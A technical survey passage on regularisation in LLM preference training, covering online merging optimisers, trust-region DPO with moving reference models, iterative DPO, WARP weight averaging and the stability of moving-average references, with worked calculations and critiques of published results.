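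In terms of the loss, the relaxed rule replaces a quadratic penalty with a linear one, which has no minimum, so under a constant step the displacement from the reference grows without limit. The push might still be useful if preference training tends to undo SFT, because it would counteract the damage. But its size doesn't depend on the amount of damage, and it continues after the policy has passed the reference.

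The second reason is the size of γ. Lu and colleagues used values between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴, and their text names 5 × 10⁻⁷ as the best for benchmark scores. They trained on about 61,000 preference pairs in batches of 128, which is 477 steps for one pass over the data. Lu, Yu and colleagues, in *Online Merging Optimizers*, the code released with the paper, provide an example script with two passes and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. That makes about 950 steps, and the total push comes to

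950 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.0005

or 0.05% of the SFT delta, if the optimiser drops nothing. The script keeps only 1% of entries at each step, which reduces the expected push to about five millionths of the SFT delta.

The push is also tiny compared with the optimiser's steps. Yu and colleagues found that SFT usually changes a parameter by less than 0.002, so the push is at most about 10⁻⁹ per step. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate, 10⁻⁶, when successive gradients agree. The push is therefore about a thousandth of the step, and could turn the update by around 0.06 degrees. Over the whole run, it adds up to about one ordinary Adam step. Adam's steps are smaller when gradients conflict, but even if they were ten times smaller, the update's direction would hardly change.

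The sign rule in OnTIES has equally little effect at this setting. The SFT delta can outweigh the optimiser's proposed step only where that step is smaller than about 10⁻⁹. Otherwise the preference step determines the sign, and OnTIES amounts to Adam with the smaller entries of each step removed.

### What happened when γ varied

Lu and colleagues varied γ in OnDARE on Qwen1.5-1.8B. The table below gives their results, plus a last column for the total push, calculated as above with nothing dropped. For comparison, ordinary AdamW scored 41.8 on the benchmark average and 4.59 on MT-Bench.

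| γ | Benchmark average | MT-Bench | Total push, as a share of the SFT delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 7.4 | 1.00 | 9.5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 37.2 | 3.13 | 4.8% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 40.1 | 4.37 | 0.95% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 41.8 | 4.66 | 0.48% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 41.6 | 4.76 | 0.10% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40.1 | 4.79 | 0.05% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 39.2 | 4.85 | 0.01% |

In these numbers, MT-Bench rises as γ falls, and the benchmark average peaks at 5 × 10⁻⁶. This contradicts the paper's commentary, according to which MT-Bench rises as γ increases and the benchmark average peaks at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The numbers are probably right, because the same commentary defines a larger γ as stronger regularisation, which should hold the preference score down.

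The best MT-Bench score comes from the smallest γ, where the SFT delta contributes almost nothing, so something else probably raised that score above AdamW's. On the benchmark average, no value of γ beat AdamW, and only 5 × 10⁻⁶ matched it. Elsewhere in the paper, Lu and colleagues report a better OnDARE result for this model, with a benchmark average of 42.3 and an MT-Bench score of 4.83. No row here matches that result on both scores. The difference may come from the reserve rate or the learning rate.

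The drift calculation doesn't fit all of these results, though. It is hard to see why the benchmark average rises by 2.4 points between γ = 10⁻⁷ and γ = 10⁻⁶, when even the larger value moves the weights by only a thousandth of the SFT delta. Some of the increase could be noise or tuning, because Lu and colleagues searched four learning rates in each ablation and the rows may use different rates.

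The collapse at 10⁻⁴ is harder to explain. The model scored 1.00 on MT-Bench, the lowest possible score, but moving a model 10% further along its SFT delta should not destroy it. One possible explanation is that training took more steps. The example script processes one pair at a time on each of eight GPUs, so two passes would take about 15,000 steps. At γ = 10⁻⁴, the push would then be 1.5 times the whole SFT delta, easily enough to ruin the model if nothing was dropped. But the paper gives a batch size of 128 for all its experiments. Even with 15,000 steps, the push at 5 × 10⁻⁷ would be only 0.8% of the SFT delta, so the case against steering at that setting doesn't depend on the batch size.

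### Dropping most of each update

If the SFT delta does so little, the gains over AdamW might come from dropping parts of the update. At γ = 0, OnDARE discards a random part of each step. Lu and colleagues call this equivalent to gradient dropout methods such as ChildTuning, which they used as a baseline at the same drop rates. The equivalence is loose because ChildTuning drops entries of the gradient before Adam processes them, while OnDARE drops entries of the finished step, so Adam's running averages still include every gradient.

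OnDARE beat ChildTuning in eight of nine comparisons across three models and three scores, and the paper's tables give conflicting results for the ninth. On Qwen1.5-1.8B, OnDARE scored 4.83 on MT-Bench and ChildTuning scored 4.62, a difference well above the judge's standard deviation of about 0.05. ChildTuning-style gradient dropout therefore doesn't account for the whole gain. Running OnDARE with γ = 0 and everything else unchanged would settle the matter, but the γ sweep stops just short of zero.

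Dropping also reduces the effective learning rate. OnDARE keeps a fraction q of the update's entries without rescaling them, which multiplies the expected step by q. The script sets the learning rate to 10⁻⁶ and q, the reserve rate, to 0.01, so the policy should move on average about as fast as it would with ordinary Adam at 10⁻⁸. Lu and colleagues tuned the AdamW baseline over six learning rates, but the lowest was 10⁻⁷. Some of the difference between the two optimisers' results could therefore come from speed, although it isn't obvious why such slow training should raise MT-Bench scores.

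The same effect complicates Lu and colleagues' ablation of the reserve rate, which they varied from 1 down to 10⁻⁵ on Qwen1.5-1.8B. Scores held up down to 5 × 10⁻⁴, a rate at which the optimiser discards 99.95% of each update. OnTIES was more sensitive than OnDARE to extremely low rates. The researchers attribute this to bias, because OnTIES always keeps the largest entries and so favours some parameters over others, while OnDARE drops entries at random.

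A policy that learned almost nothing would also look stable in this test. The reference model itself scored 41.8 on the benchmark average, the same as the AdamW policy, and 4.37 on MT-Bench. With 950 steps and a reserve rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a parameter receives 0.5 Adam steps on average, and about 62% of parameters never receive one, so the policy would hardly have moved from its reference. Yu and colleagues' tests of DARE are better evidence of redundancy, because rescaling preserved the expected size of the change.

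### Merging less often

To connect their method with offline merging, Lu and colleagues tested a version that merges every K steps, where K = 1 is the online optimiser. This version takes K ordinary Adam steps and adds up the changes. It then returns to the weights from the last merge and applies the accumulated change combined with the SFT delta.

They describe the other extreme, a single merge at the end, as offline merging. That is true of the full merge but not of the relaxed one. With nothing dropped, the relaxed rule ends at

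θ_ref + (1 − γ)(θ − θ_ref) + γτ_ref

which overshoots the offline merge by γτ_ref. At γ = 0.5, a normal value for a one-off merge, the policy would end up half an SFT delta too far along.

Lu and colleagues tested K at 5, 10, 50, 100 and 200 on Qwen1.5-1.8B. As merges became rarer, the MT-Bench score fell substantially and gradually approached the AdamW score, while the benchmark average fell less. They conclude that frequent merging matters more for gaining reward than for preventing forgetting.

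This result is odd for a regulariser. A pull towards the reference should protect old abilities but lower the reward somewhat, so merging less often should have raised the preference score. The result makes more sense if the benefit comes from how dropping affects the optimiser. The experiment also changes the amount of merging along with its timing. In a run of 950 steps, raising K from 1 to 200 cuts the number of merges from 950 to 4, so at a fixed γ the total pull becomes more than 200 times smaller.

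### Cost and use

Online merging requires keeping the SFT delta in memory throughout training, which takes about 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision. The constant pull usually needs no extra copy, because it uses θ_ref, which DPO normally keeps loaded to compute log-ratios.

LoRA is a harder limit, because the optimiser has no full-size step to mix with a full-size SFT delta. According to Lu and colleagues, the method works with LoRA only when the reference model was also trained with LoRA adapters. As a workaround, they suggest GaLore, which trains all the weights but compresses the gradients. The constant pull works with LoRA directly. If training adds an adapter to the reference model, the adapter's contribution is the displacement from that model, so the optimiser can shrink it.

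Alibaba's Qwen team, which developed the optimisers, used them in its own models. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes two stages of DPO, first on a fixed set of preference pairs and then on answers that the current policy writes and a reward model ranks. The team used online merging to limit the alignment tax. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes one pass over about 150,000 pairs with a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷. The pairs covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and logical reasoning. The SFT model wrote the answers, and those that passed quality checks became the chosen ones. The method was therefore practical enough for large released models, though its use there doesn't show which part of it helped.

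### Later work returns to the plain pull

Work from 2025 and 2026 on merging during training returns to averaging the weights themselves. Two studies of supervised fine-tuning are informative because the damage was larger and easier to measure than in most preference training.

Kleiman and colleagues merge the model with a fixed earlier copy a few times during training and once at the end. More merges at the same γ would pull the model more strongly toward that copy, so some of their experiments lower γ as the number of merges rises. For example, four merges at γ = 0.16 shrink an initial displacement from the copy by about half, the same as one merge at γ = 0.5.

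One experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and then on three legal classification tasks. At a total weight of 0.5, merging during training preserved about as much mathematics accuracy as merging once at the end, but legal accuracy was 1.95 percentage points higher over three matched runs. This is direct evidence that continuing to train from the merged weights helps. Later steps can recover some of the performance on the new task that was lost in the merge, without again losing performance on the old one.

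The total weight gives fairly smooth control over the trade-off between mathematics and legal accuracy. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 increased mathematics accuracy from 69.9% to 73.0% and lowered legal accuracy from 91.2% to 88.1%. At 0.9, the model lost only 0.4 points of its original mathematics accuracy and gained 45.8 points on law. The difference between merging and ordinary fine-tuning was larger with Llama 2-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on law destroyed nearly all of that model's mathematical ability, while merging preserved much of it.

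Merging didn't always beat the alternatives. Kleiman and colleagues used LoRA to train models on four text classification tasks in turn, and compared merging with AIMMerging, a more elaborate method that also replays old examples. Merging was 1.0 point more accurate at 14 billion parameters but 2.7 points less accurate at 1.7 billion.

*ORBIT* (Verma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) measures the policy's distance from the original weights after each training step and averages the policy equally with the original model only if that distance exceeds a threshold. The distance therefore rises to the threshold, drops to about half of it and starts rising again. Larger steps only make the merges more frequent, whereas under a constant pull, doubling the step size doubles the distance at which the policy settles.

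They tested this on Gemma3-1B, trained to recommend products by predicting the identifier of a customer's next purchase. Ordinary fine-tuning removed essentially all of the model's measured language ability within the first 2,000 of 50,000 steps. Averaging the fine-tuned model with the original afterwards did not produce a model good at both language and recommendation at any ratio they tried. One would expect this once the fine-tuned model is too far from the original for interpolation to work. ORBIT retained much of both abilities, and did better than either an L2-SP penalty or merging on a fixed schedule.

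Verma and colleagues measured distance in two ways, as the L2 distance and as the share of parameters whose sign had changed. The second requires only one bit per parameter to compare the models. Preference training takes much smaller steps and probably flips few signs, so the L2 distance would be the more natural trigger there.

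## What happens when the policy is merged into the reference model?

Pulling the policy towards its reference model limits how far training can move the policy. Merging the policy into the reference loosens that limit, because the reference then follows the policy and the loss compares the policy with a recent version of itself instead of with the original SFT model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* that this reduces over-optimisation, although a looser limit might be expected to make it worse.

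They test both soft updates,

θ_ref ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_ref

and hard updates, which copy the policy into the reference every τ training steps.

Both updates change the reference, and therefore the loss from the next step onwards. They don't change the policy, and no gradient flows through the reference. The updates work with any loss that compares the policy with a reference. Gorbatovski and colleagues apply them to DPO, IPO and KTO, and call the results TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO. TR stands for "trust region", a term for optimisation methods that keep each move within a region around the current point. In the TR variants, this region moves with the reference.

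### The curvature argument

During DPO training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers usually both fall. Gorbatovski and colleagues trace this to an identity. The average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over answers sampled from the reference model is −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is zero at the start and negative once the two distributions differ. SFT often trains the reference model on the chosen answers, so they resemble its samples, and their probability should tend to fall too. Probabilities sum to one, so the lost probability must go to other answers, including out-of-distribution ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues associate this shift with over-optimisation.

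The next step concerns the shape of the loss. Write m = β(h_c − h_r) for the scaled margin. The matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. For one pair it is

∇²L = −σ(−m)∇²m + σ(−m)(1 − σ(−m)) · ∇m∇mᵀ

Both terms shrink towards zero as m grows, so the loss surface flattens. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesise that this flatness makes it hard to reverse an early drop in the probability of the answers in the data. Refreshing the reference brings m back towards zero and restores the curvature.

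The earlier worked example had β = 0.1, h_c = +2 and h_r = −3. For small updates, log-probabilities change roughly in proportion to the change in weights. A soft update with α = 0.6 moves the reference 60% of the way to the policy, so it removes about 60% of each log-ratio, leaving h_c ≈ 0.8 and h_r ≈ −1.2.

| | Gap h_c − h_r | Gradient weight σ(−m) | Curvature factor σ(−m)(1 − σ(−m)) |
|---|---|---|---|
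| Before the refresh | 5 | 0.378 | 0.235 |
| After a soft update, α = 0.6 | 2 | 0.450 | 0.248 |
| After a hard update | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The gradient weight recovers noticeably, but the curvature factor had lost only 6% of its starting value. At this β, the gap would have to reach about 18 for the curvature factor to fall to half its starting value. Vanishing curvature is therefore much less of a problem for a pair like this one than for pairs that the policy already separates by a wide margin.

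The argument is also missing a step. The reference model affects only the size of the update from a single pair, so refreshing it can't reverse the update's direction. If the loss is lowering the chosen answer's probability, a refresh speeds up the decline.

With many pairs, a refresh changes the direction of the average update because it changes how much each pair counts. Suppose a second pair has a gap of −5. Its gradient weight is 0.622, so it counts about 1.6 times as much as the first pair. After a hard update, both have a weight of 0.5. The refresh erases the record of which pairs the policy has already learned, so easy pairs again count as much as difficult ones. This could help if many difficult pairs are mislabelled, or do harm if the policy keeps exaggerating whatever made the easy pairs easy. The change in relative weights probably matters more than the change in overall strength,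 since Adam largely cancels any change that scales all gradients equally.

The curvature argument is weaker for IPO because, as Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge, the Hessian of its squared loss has a term that does not vanish as the gap nears its target. But updating the reference affects IPO more directly, because the loss sets its target gap relative to the current reference. At β = 0.1, the policy has to open a further gap of 5 after each hard update. This removes the stopping point that was IPO's main advantage over DPO. There is no derivation for KTO, because its baseline makes the Hessian hard to work out.

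### How far behind the reference stays

The tie to the SFT model depends on how closely the reference follows the policy. Suppose the policy moves by the same amount u at every step, and a refresh with weight α happens every K steps. If the policy is a distance D from the reference just before a refresh, it is (1 − α)D away just after, and the next K steps add Ku. The distance settles where

D = (1 − α)D + Ku, which gives D = Ku/α

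| Refresh | Steps behind, just before a refresh | Steps behind, just after |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, every step | 10 | 9 |
| α = 0.6, every step | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Hard update, every 64 steps | 64 | 0 |
| Hard update, every 512 steps | 512 | 0 |
| α = 0.6, every 512 steps | 853 | 341 |

With α = 0.6 at every step, the reference is always less than two steps behind the policy. The original SFT weights' share of the average shrinks to 0.4 after one step and to about 0.01% after ten. Every margin therefore stays close to zero, and every pair keeps a gradient weight close to 0.5. In effect, the loss keeps widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers without limit. β also stops mattering, because it now only scales the gradient, and Adam cancels the scale.

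So the frequency of the refresh matters a great deal. The paper describes the soft update as part of every optimisation step, but the libraries that implement TR-DPO use an interval. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used library for preference training, lists two settings for the method, a mixing weight (α) and a number of steps between refreshes. EasyDeL, another training library, sets these to 0.9 and 64 by default, which would leave the reference about 71 steps behind just before each refresh. Someone who copies α = 0.6 from the paper into a library could get a reference that is two steps old or one that is hundreds of steps old, depending on the interval.

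A moving reference adds little training time. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO runs took 2.9% longer with hard updates and 4.0% longer with soft ones. However, it rules out precomputing the reference's log-probabilities and then unloading the model, a common way to save memory. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page lists a moving reference as unsupported with precomputed log-probabilities, and also with adapter training that keeps no separate reference model.

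### A toy problem with one preference pair

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a problem small enough to track every possible answer and see where the probability goes. A tiny recurrent network wrote a short sequence by choosing one of three actions at each step. They trained it on three sequences as a stand-in for SFT, then ran 200 epochs of preference training on one pair made from two of those sequences. They repeated this with 100 random seeds.

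DPO and IPO moved some probability to sequences outside the preference pair. Updating the reference model, either softly at α = 0.6 or with hard updates every 8 steps, raised the probability of the chosen sequence and lowered that of the out-of-distribution sequences. KTO did not over-optimise even with a fixed reference, so the problem could not be used to test TR-KTO.

These results are consistent with the idea that DPO stalls, but they don't show that refreshing the reference moves the policy in a better direction. With only one pair, DPO and TR-DPO follow the same path through weight space at different speeds, as long as the steps are small and follow the plain gradient. IPO also follows this path until it reaches its target gap. The runs with a moving reference may just have got further along the path in 200 epochs, to a point where the chosen sequence dominates. If so, DPO might reach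 that point with longer training, and IPO with a smaller β.

Gorbatovski and colleagues used real data to compare a DPO run with TR-DPO runs that had moved equally far from the SFT model in KL divergence. Both the chosen and the rejected texts were more probable under TR-DPO, which suggests that less probability had leaked to other answers. The TR-DPO models also gave better answers, so keeping probability on text like the training data may matter more than making the rejected answers improbable.

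### Varying α and τ

The main sweep used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with β = 0.05 and one pass over the data. The datasets were Anthropic-HH, which contains conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Reddit TL;DR, which contains summaries of long posts. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an ordinary DPO model on 500 test prompts. The table gives the updated-reference model's win and loss percentages, and the rest are ties.

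| Update | Anthropic-HH: wins | Losses | TL;DR: wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, α = 0.1 | 40.0 | 37.8 | 41.2 | 48.6 |
| Soft, α = 0.3 | 38.2 | 36.4 | 46.0 | 42.0 |
| Soft, α = 0.5 | 42.8 | 35.4 | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Soft, α = 0.6 | 42.4 | 32.4 | 46.6 | 41.2 |
| Soft, α = 0.7 | 42.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 51.2 |
| Soft, α = 0.8 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 19.0 | 75.4 |
| Hard, τ = 64 | 29.6 | 51.0 | 30.4 | 59.6 |
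| Hard, τ = 128 | 39.8 | 40.0 | 36.8 | 49.8 |
| Hard, τ = 256 | 41.0 | 35.0 | 42.4 | 44.8 |
| Hard, τ = 512 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 47.4 | 42.0 |
| Hard, τ = 1,024 | 42.8 | 34.6 | – | – |

A reference that follows the policy too closely is clearly harmful. The best soft setting was α = 0.6 on both datasets. The best hard setting on TL;DR was τ = 512, which was also close to the best on Anthropic-HH. Gorbatovski and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. On these ratings, soft updates with α = 0.5 and 0.6 and hard updates with τ = 512 and 1,024 all beat DPO by more than chance would explain. But these values don't carry over to other models. On Llama-3-8B, the best settings for DPO and IPO were α = 0.8 and τ = 32, while α = 0.9 or τ below 16 made training unstable.

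The evidence for a gain is weaker than the evidence for harm. On TL;DR, Gorbatovski and colleagues report p-values just under 0.05 for both α = 0.6 and τ = 512. They use Fisher's exact test, which treats the wins and losses as if they came from two separate sets of 500 prompts. A sign test is better suited to paired comparisons, and it gives about 0.11 for both settings. On Anthropic-HH, the sign test gives about 0.006 for α = 0.6 and 0.03 for τ = 512. The result for α = 0.6 is good evidence of a gain, even allowing for the number of settings in the sweep.

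The timing of the hard updates raises a further doubt. At a batch size of 128, one pass over TL;DR takes about 573 steps, so τ = 512 refreshes the reference only once, with 61 steps left. Until then, the method is identical to DPO. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, as it usually does in such schedules, those 61 steps account for about 1.4% of the run's total learning rate. On Anthropic-HH, τ = 1,024 also refreshes the reference only once, with about 4% of the total learning rate left. It is hard to see how such late refreshes could produce gains as large as those of any other setting. Every comparison used the same DPO baseline, so one slightly weak baseline run would have inflated all the gains.

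The sweep's results don't fit soft updates at every step or every 512 steps. If the updates came at every step, α = 0.6 would keep the reference much closer to the policy than hard updates every 64 steps do, so it should have done at least as badly as those hard updates, but it did far better. A β of 0.01 also made the model repeat words at α = 0.6, although β should hardly matter when the reference is refreshed at every step. If the updates came every 512 steps, α = 0.8 would lie between α = 0.6 and a hard update. Both of those won on TL;DR, but α = 0.8 lost three quarters of its comparisons.

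One possible explanation is rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, roughly sixty times the learning rate in these runs. If the reference was in this format, many soft updates would have rounded to no change. The reference could then have lagged the policy by tens or hundreds of steps despite an update at every step.

Results for the other two losses were mixed. TR-IPO beat IPO on Anthropic-HH at every α from 0.1 to 0.7 and every τ from 128 up. TR-KTO clearly beat KTO only at α = 0.6 and τ = 512, and it lost 79% of its comparisons at both α = 0.1 and τ = 1,024. Those last two settings should be close to ordinary KTO, and the τ = 1,024 run differs from it only at the very end. The poor results are therefore more likely to come from a fault in those runs than from the method.

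Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted a smoothed curve of the average gradient weight during training. Larger α and smaller τ raised the weight, which is consistent with their argument. But all the plotted values, including those for ordinary DPO, lie between about 0.43 and 0.52, and a pair with a weight of 0.43 still has 98% of its starting curvature factor. Some pairs may have had very large margins that the average hides, but the average gives no sign that the loss surface as a whole had flattened. The settings that raised the weight most also did not give the best answers, since τ = 64 raised it more than τ = 512 but lost to DPO. If a moving reference helps, restored curvature is probably not the main reason.

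### Fixed and updated references have different optima

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* that fixed and updated references solve different problems. With a fixed reference, training maximises reward within a certain distance of the SFT model. When the reference is updated every round, training ends up maximising the reward itself, and the penalty limits only how far the policy moves in one round. They liken this to mirror descent, an optimisation method that takes repeated limited steps from its latest solution.

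The formula for the optimal policy shows why. One round of training to the optimum gives a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the next reference and the reward stays the same, the second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds, the policy is

π_k ∝ π_SFT · exp(k · r/β)

This is the optimum for a fixed SFT reference with the coefficient β/k. As k grows, the policy concentrates on the answer with the highest reward. Soft updates slow this but don't prevent it. Under the same first-order approximation as before, the effective coefficient after k rounds is β/(1 + (k − 1)α). With β = 0.1, three rounds reduce the coefficient to 0.033 with hard updates and to 0.045 with soft updates at α = 0.6.

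Whether this is good depends on the reward. Xiong and colleagues trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, and marked an answer as preferred if its final result was correct. They trained it for three rounds, with newly written answers in each, and used a β of 0.1 for both kinds of reference.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 77.5% | 46.1% |
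| After round 1 | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| After round 3, fixed reference | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| After round 3, reference updated each round | 83.9% | 51.2% |

The updated reference was clearly better. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this is because checking the final answer is more accurate than a reward for general chat, so there is less to over-optimise. The model with the fixed reference finished below the first-round model, which had the same reference. This is odd, because a tighter constraint should slow progress rather than reverse it. The drop is small enough to be noise, but the gap between the two final models is too large to be explained that way.

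Moving the reference made the answers that the model wrote for each new round more alike, and so less useful as contrasting pairs. Taking a third of the answers from the previous round's model raised the final MATH score from 49.5% to 51.2%. Preference training improved accuracy only when the model had few attempts at each problem. With more than 16 attempts, the SFT model solved about as many problems as the trained ones. This fits the formula, in which every round reweights answers that the SFT model could already write. Xiong and colleagues expect an updated reference to do worse outside the training domain, where staying close to the SFT model protects against forgetting.

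### When the reference itself degrades

If the policy has begun to deteriorate, a refresh copies the damage into the reference, and the preference loss then holds the policy near a damaged model. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports this in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps and can be trained with a version of DPO. When Kang and colleagues replaced the reference with the policy every 32 training steps, Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost its ability to produce plausible images. More frequent updates did more harm, as they did with Pythia.

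To fix this, they limit how far the reference can drift from the pre-trained model. During training, they estimate the drift from the difference between the two models' denoising losses on a few preferred images from the batch. Once the estimate passes a threshold, they freeze the reference for the rest of the run. They considered adding a second penalty to keep the policy close to the pre-trained model, but expected it to restrict the movement that the updates were meant to allow.

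Each model's score is how often its images beat those of the untrained model, averaged over five automated judges. DPO with a fixed reference scored 69.4%, and adding the capped updates raised this to 76.8%. With the cap, the method beat the baseline at all three intervals tested (32, 64 and 128 steps). Resetting the reference to the pre-trained model whenever it passed the threshold scored only 69.6%, so the benefit seems to depend on the reference staying in its new position.

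They chose a very small threshold by experiment, 0.005 on their divergence estimate. A language model would need its own measure, such as the KL divergence between the current reference and the SFT model on a sample of prompts. Once the reference freezes, training becomes ordinary DPO with a later starting point. The cap limits how far the reference can drift, but the policy can still move as far from the frozen reference as β allows.

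## Does a moving-average reference keep reinforcement learning stable?

In DPO, the reference model affects only the size of the update from a single pair. In reinforcement learning, where the policy generates its own answers and a reward scores them, the reference also affects the direction of the update, because the gradient of the KL penalty points back towards it.

With a fixed reference, a strong penalty makes the policy stop improving early, while a weak one lets it drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward. Frequent soft updates with a small α produce a moving-average reference, which is meant to avoid this trade-off.

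Elastic Reset, an early method from 2023, keeps a moving average of the policy during reinforcement learning. At intervals it replaces the policy with that average, then resets the average to the starting model. Each reset undoes recent drift, and the policy regains its reward quickly because the average still contains part of what the policy had learned. But Elastic Reset doesn't use the average as the reference for the penalty, as Zhang and Ba (2026) point out in *EMA Policy Gradient*.

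### The three merges in WARP

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) used a moving-average reference in reinforcement learning. Its method, "weight averaged rewarded policies", merges weights during training, between separately trained policies, and with the starting model.

The reference is a moving average of the policy's weights, updated at every step with α = 0.01. It settles about 100 steps behind the policy. The starting weights make up half of it after 69 steps and less than 1% after 500. The penalty therefore keeps the policy close to the SFT model at first, but soon limits only how far the policy can move in about 100 steps. Ramé and colleagues describe this as automatic annealing of the penalty. They also argue that averaged weights often perform better than the latest ones, so the penalty pulls the policy towards a slightly better model. In their runs with a fixed reference,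 the moving average of each policy did at least as well as the policy itself at a given KL divergence.

After training, WARP merges two or more policies that started from the same weights and saw the prompts in different orders. The policies' weight changes were almost at right angles to each other, whereas in earlier work on supervised fine-tuning the angle was usually between 40 and 80 degrees. Ramé and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning produces more varied changes because each policy trains on its own answers.

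They merge the changes by spherical interpolation, one layer at a time. For two changes Δ_1 and Δ_2 at an angle Ω, the midpoint is

θ_merged = θ_start + (Δ_1 + Δ_2) / (2 cos(Ω/2))

When the two changes are at 90 degrees to each other, the spherical merge multiplies each by 0.71, whereas a plain average multiplies each by 0.5. The spherical merge is therefore 41% further from the start than the plain average, in the same direction, which is equivalent to extrapolating with γ = −0.41.

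We can estimate the effect of each merge with a first-order approximation, assuming that both policies gain the same reward G and their changes have the same length.

| Merge of two policies at 90 degrees | Reward gain | Length of the change | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either policy alone | G | 1 | 1 |
| Plain average | G | 0.71 | about 0.5 |
| Spherical interpolation | 1.41 G | 1 | about 1 |

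The gain comes from the part of the change that raises the reward in both runs, while the parts specific to one run shrink. The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Plain averaging mainly lowered the KL divergence, and spherical interpolation raised the reward at a slightly higher KL divergence. Merging more policies strengthened both effects.

The approximation also implies that extrapolating from a plain average should work as well as spherical interpolation. If the angle were the same in every layer, the two methods would trace the same line through weight space. Ramé and colleagues found that the methods performed similarly at low KL divergence, but extrapolated averages did worse at high rewards, possibly because the angle differs between layers.

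The last merge interpolates from the merged policy back towards the starting weights. This is the one-off averaging described earlier, usually with γ = 0.7. The next iteration starts from the result, with new training runs and merges.

### Reward and KL divergence on Gemma

Ramé and colleagues trained Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, on conversation prompts. They used a variant of REINFORCE, an algorithm that changes the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its reward. Runs normally lasted 9,000 steps.

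With a fixed reference and no penalty, the reward rose fast, but the KL divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, which the researchers took as a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. With β = 0.1, the reward levelled off at about −0.62, and with β = 0.01 at about −0.46. The moving-average run used β = 0.1, and its reward kept rising past both levels.

The moving reference unsurprisingly got further than the fixed one at the same β, since its penalty loosens over time. Comparing rewards at the same KL divergence is fairer. In that comparison, the fixed reference with β = 0.01 matched the moving one as long as the policy stayed close to the SFT model. The moving reference did better only when the policy was further away, where Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model reflects human preferences less reliably. They were already using the largest reward model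 available, so they had no stronger one to check the gains against.

As γ rose, interpolating towards the start lowered the reward slowly at first and the KL divergence almost in proportion, so the curve of reward against KL bowed outwards. It also lay above the curves from the training runs, which means that merging back was better than stopping early. This depended heavily on merging independent policies first. The gain was much smaller with a single policy, and averaging four checkpoints from the same run before interpolating didn't help.

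Ramé and colleagues ran five iterations with two policies in each. They then compared the models' answers with those of other open models, scoring each comparison from −1.5 (much worse) to +1.5 (much better).

| Model | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 (Google's release) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Moving-average reference only | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, 1 iteration | 0.23 | 0.13 |
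| WARP, 3 iterations | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, 5 iterations | 0.24 | 0.17 |

With the moving-average reference alone, the model only matched the existing release. The other merges and repeating the procedure produced the improvement over that release, and progress stopped after the third iteration. By then WARP had used 46,000 training steps, about five times as many as one ordinary run. Ramé and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it offers a way to turn extra compute into a better policy. But the comparison doesn't show what the same compute would have achieved without merging.

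The model from the third iteration also beat Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six ability benchmarks in the paper. It scored 66.8 on GSM8K, compared with 55.6 for Gemma 7B 1.1, and 57.6 on MMLU, compared with 56.4. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure the alignment tax, which would require scores for the SFT model and for a policy trained on the same data without merging. The two models compared here may differ in much more than merging.

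### What the stability condition covers

Zhang and Ba analysed how a moving-average reference behaves during training. They start from an approximation that holds when the policy is close to its reference. Write δ = θ − θ_ref for the lag between them. Along one direction in weight space, the KL divergence is then about ½λδ². The curvature λ measures how sharply the policy's output probabilities change when its weights move in that direction. If g is the gradient of the reward and lr is the learning rate, one step changes the policy and the lag as follows:

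θ ← θ + lr·g − lr·β·λ·δ

δ ← (1 − α − lr·β·λ)·δ + lr·g

The bracket in the second line determines what happens to a disturbance in the lag. If its value is between 0 and 1, the disturbance shrinks smoothly. If it is between −1 and 0, the lag overshoots and changes sign at each step while shrinking. Below −1, the swings grow until training fails. The largest curvature, λ_max, becomes unstable first, which gives these ranges:

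| Value of lr·β·λ_max | With α = 0.01 | Behaviour of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 − α | up to 0.99 | Settles smoothly |
| Between 1 − α and 2 − α | 0.99 to 1.99 | Oscillates but settles |
| Above 2 − α | above 1.99 | Oscillates more and more widely |

For example, at lr·β·λ = 1.5 the bracket is −0.51, so each swing is about half the size of the last. At 2.1 the bracket is −1.11, so each swing is 11% larger than the last.

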